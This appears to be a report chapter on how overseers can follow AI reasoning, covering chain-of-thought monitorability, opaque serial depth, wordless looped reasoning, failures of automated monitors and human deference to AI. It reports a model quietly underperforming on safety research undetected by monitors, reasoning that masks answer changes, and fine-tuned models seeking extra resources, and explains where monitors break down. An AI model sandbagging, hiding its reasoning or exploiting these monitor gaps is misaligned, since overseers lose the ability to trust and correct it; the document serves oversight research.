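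For other uses, the measures have to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. This flexibility matters when delay is harmful. The Act treats AI that ranks emergency calls as high-risk, but requiring human approval could lead to deaths if it delayed every call by two minutes. A dispatcher could instead overrule the ranking while the ambulance is already on its way, which provides oversight without delaying the response.

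The duty would not have helped in July 2026, because the main model behind the incident was an internal research model that OpenAI had never put on the market. The Next Web points out that the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which include reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, apply only once a company has put the model on the market.

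## What overseers can learn from a system's reasoning while it runs

People need to know what a system plans to do before they can approve or stop it. The most direct way to find out is to read the system's chain of thought while it works, but there is usually far too much of it. A model that writes 60 tokens per second, near the standard speed of the leading models in late 2026, produces 216,000 tokens in an hour, or about 160,000 words. A person reading 240 words per minute would need about 11 hours to read them all. If that person read for the same hour the model was writing, they would get through only what it wrote in the first five minutes.

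How far the reader falls behind depends on why the decision takes an hour:

| What fills the hour | Tokens written | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| One stream at 60 tokens per second | 216,000 | 11 hours |
| One stream at 60 tokens per second, with 50 minutes spent waiting for tools | 36,000 | 1.9 hours |
| One stream at 5 tokens per second | 18,000 | 56 minutes |
| 100 streams at 60 tokens per second | 21.6 million | 1,125 hours |

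A slower system is easier to follow if each token takes longer, but AI systems have become slower mainly by writing more, which makes them harder to follow. Generating tokens faster leaves readers even further behind. At 2.5 times the speed, 216,000 tokens that would have taken an hour arrive in 24 minutes.

When many AI agents work in parallel, they write more than any team of people could read. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. One person reading for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 3,400 years to read them all.

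Overseers could read only parts of the reasoning, but it is hard to know which parts. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) asked people how they look for errors in chains of thought. Long chains overloaded them, and they lost track of the argument where the model corrected itself or branched off. To find errors, some checked the initial plan, others checked the key assumptions, and one looked for repetition.

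*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning mattered to its answer, then tested whether the text alone reveals the important steps. The text reveals them fairly well when the answer is wrong, but hardly at all when it is right. This helps an overseer find mistakes, but is much less helpful for detecting a harmful plan, which can rest on correct reasoning.

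### Why hard problems leave a written record

Long reasoning still has an advantage for overseers. If a problem needs more sequential steps than a current language model can do in one pass, the model has to do some of the work in text, where people can read it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) sets out this argument formally.

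Even if the argument is right, the text may not contain what an overseer wants to know. A model deciding whether to move a company's cash might write out pages of arithmetic about interest rates, yet decide in a single pass, without writing anything about it, to ignore the company's rule on approved banks.

Extra text can also help a model even when it contains no reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer competition mathematics questions immediately. Appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to the question raised its score by about 12 percentage points, presumably because the extra tokens gave it more room to compute in parallel.

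### Are longer chains of thought easier to monitor?

In late 2025, the reasoning that several leading models wrote on difficult tests scored highly for clarity and completeness by at least one measure. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The method measures how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues warn that it can't replace tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

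Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning length directly in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong answer. They then checked whether the model switched to that answer and whether it mentioned the hint. They varied the length of reasoning in one small model, Qwen3-4B, using four methods that shorten reasoning and four that encourage more of it.

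The model tended to mention the hint more often under methods that produced longer output (a correlation of 0.63), and the hint tended to have less hidden influence (−0.63). Eight methods are too few for a firm conclusion, and they differ in more than length. The model also resisted the hint more often when it wrote more, which itself reduces hidden influence, so some of the improvement came from better answers rather than greater openness.

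The best evidence on a leading model comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra performed a range of tasks. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the monitor and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed Astra's answer or which steps Astra had used to solve a problem. In different runs, the monitor received only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions and final output, or everything it had written.

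OpenAI's score combines two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains:

score = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of harmless cases it clears

A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of harmless ones scores 0.72. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Scores generally rose as the chain of thought got longer, and monitors that could read it did much better than those that saw only actions. But at most lengths, Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of the older model, Sol. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, but remained in two sets of tasks. In one of these, which covered health questions, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while its chain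 of thought gave reasons that appeared independent of the change.

Longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor, at least for an automated reader that can read all of it. The comparison with Sol suggests that a more capable model can become harder to oversee just because it needs fewer words. Astra's actions, however, were somewhat easier to monitor than Sol's.

### Opaque serial depth

A model's opaque serial depth is the amount of sequential computation it can do without producing readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced the term. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned it into a measure that developers could report for each model.

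To calculate the depth, one breaks the model's computation into simple operations on two numbers and finds the longest chain of them that doesn't pass through readable text. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to write it by imitating material that people can understand. For a standard model, Redwood Research gives the approximation

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ *width* + log₂ *length* + 17)

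with both logarithms rounded up. Here *width* is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token internally, and *length* is how many tokens it can take into account. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a length of 131,072 has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. If it could read twice as much text, the depth would rise only to 8,700.

The same hypothetical model would have very different depths if it reasoned in other ways:

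| How the model reasons | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| It writes 1,000 tokens | 8,600 |
| It writes 1,000 tokens, looping through all its layers four times for each | 34,400 |
| It passes its internal state from step to step 1,000 times without relying on text | 8.6 million |
| It keeps unreadable notes and builds on them in later tasks | No fixed limit |

Among open models that reason in text, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown slowly in recent years because developers have mostly added sequential computation by having models write more.

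A developer can calculate the depth before training a model, so it is useful for deciding what to build. However, it measures only how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. It doesn't measure whether the text the model does write is clear or honest. For example, training a model to write very tersely can make its reasoning unreadable without changing its depth.

### Reasoning without words

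Some experimental systems feed the model's internal state back into its first layer instead of writing out its reasoning as text. A token chosen from a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while an internal state of 2,048 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold nearly 33,000. Each step can therefore pass on far more of the work done so far, and the system may need fewer steps.

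The looped network described earlier, for example, needed six passes for a task that took 32 steps with a chain of thought. If each pass or step takes 20 milliseconds, the looped network finishes in 0.12 seconds instead of 0.64, but it leaves no written reasoning for overseers to read. A company that adopts such a network for speed therefore weakens oversight too, even if it doesn't mean to.

A model that loops four times per token might write 15 tokens per second instead of 60, which gives a reader four times as long for each word, but three of every four passes leave no text to read. Slower writing helps the reader only when it has another cause, such as the model's size or the speed of its chips.

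Speed and readability don't always conflict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same software to calculate a depth of 4,096 for a sparse model that uses 11 billion weights per token and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model of similar active size. The sparse model's depth is lower largely because it has fewer layers.

GPT-6 Astra can do much more without written reasoning than its predecessors could. The UK AI Security Institute tested it this way on competition mathematics, and OpenAI's system card gives the results. Astra solved half of the problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol reached that success rate on problems that take people 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

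*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 31 sets of short-answer tasks, including puzzles and programming, and estimated that the model's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra did too well for the tests to measure it properly, so the estimate includes ten imaginary sets of tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumes Astra would fail them all. Without those, the estimate would have been 2.5 hours.

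People disagree about why monitorability fell. *Astra is Hard to Monitor*, an essay on the model's safety tests, quotes an OpenAI researcher who attributes the fall to greater intelligence rather than any change in design. The essay considers the drop too large for that explanation, and notes that Astra makes some use of recurrent depth, OpenAI's looping technique. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. The OpenAI researcher's explanation would be more worrying for overseers. Developers can choose not to use loops, but if ability alone reduces what a model has to write, more capable models will tend to reveal less.

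### When reasoning hides a change in the model

Reasoning can also make two different models look alike. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions. One copy learned only from correct answers. In another, three quarters of the answers were subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked both about something else entirely, such as whether they would take more resources or access than a task required, and compared how often each declined. Limiting how long the models could reason before answering gave these gaps, in percentage points:

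| Reasoning before the answer | 75% harmful training | 100% harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 40 |
| 256 tokens | 5 | 20 |
| 1,024 tokens | 2 | 16 |
| 4,096 tokens | 4 | 17 |

With 256 tokens, which a model can write in about four seconds, most of the difference at 75% disappeared. The medical advice followed the same pattern. The model trained on 75% harmful answers gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with its usual reasoning and on 42% with reasoning switched off.

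Reading the reasoning would not have exposed the change. The model reasoned its way to a self-interested conclusion and then gave an acceptable answer in under 2% of replies. Kaplan suggests that the harmful training, which contained no written reasoning, may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning first. Deliberation may also have let its original safety training take effect. Even 256 tokens of repeated dots seemed to narrow the gap, though that result is less certain.

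Reasoning improved the answers of every copy, which is in one respect good news about slow decisions. The copy trained on correct advice declined extra resources 84% of the time without reasoning and 97% of the time with 4,096 tokens of reasoning. But an overseer who has checked only a system's slow decisions may know little about its fast ones. A company that tests a model at a high effort setting and then runs it at a low one, or uses it as the fast controller beside a slow planner, could be relying on behaviour it has never seen.

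Kaplan tested two small models, only one of which can reason, and caused the change deliberately. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large in leading systems. But testing a system with reasoning both on and off takes few resources and would reveal a gap of this kind.

### Summaries and automated monitors

Overseers can't read all of a system's reasoning, so they need a summary. Cutting an hour's reasoning to a fiftieth of its length would leave about 3,200 words, or 13 minutes of reading. If the summary arrived in instalments, an overseer could keep up with the system as it worked.

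Outsiders often have to rely on summaries of a system's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed companies' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI gave customers summaries and a count of reasoning tokens, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic offered summaries or fuller text, though some of its most capable models showed neither by default. Summaries may also be missing, as up to 80% were when the UK AI Security Institute ran Astra on long simulated cyberattacks.

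How much a summary helps also depends on the reader. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers predicted whether a model's answer was correct. How much a summary or the full reasoning helped them varied greatly with their ability and with whether they could see the original question.

An automated monitor can read the full text quickly because a language model processes existing text in parallel. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that one such monitor already checks everything Astra does with tools for outside customers, at "significant compute cost".

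These monitors have weaknesses that matter most for slow decisions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict the drop. When the record contained nothing to distinguish good behaviour from bad, monitors scored about 50% at every length. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its own monitors had missed most cases in which Astra did worse work on safety research without saying so.

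Monitors can also raise too many alarms. Yang and colleagues found that their monitor missed only about 2% of cases with one model but wrongly flagged about 55%, often because the model had mentioned a hint before rejecting it. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 runs, ten of them harmful, that rate would produce about 550 flags, fewer than 2% of them real, leaving staff with hundreds of long transcripts to read. Yang and colleagues had more success when they trained a small monitor to quote the evidence for each flag, which also gives a person something short to check.

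### Why people defer to AI

Someone has to decide whether to believe what the monitor reports. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes research by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School on how people use an AI's answers. Participants worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and some could consult a chatbot that Shaw and Nave had secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

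Compared with people who had no chatbot, people who consulted it were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time.

On these figures, consulting the AI helps on average if it is right more than 37.5% of the time, since 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. A monitor that is right 99% of the time would therefore be well worth consulting, but the overseer is there for the remaining 1% of cases, where the monitor's advice would make the overseer do worse. The puzzles were short and had one right answer, so the effect may be larger or smaller for someone judging hours of reasoning about a merger.

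People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who enjoyed working through problems were less likely to. People also rejected wrong answers far more often when Shaw and Nave rewarded accuracy and told them immediately whether each answer was right. Real oversight seldom provides such feedback, because a reviewer may never learn that an approved plan was a mistake. A company could provide it by occasionally planting a plan with a known fault among the real ones, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its study of approvals. It would then tell the reviewer straight away whether they had caught the fault.
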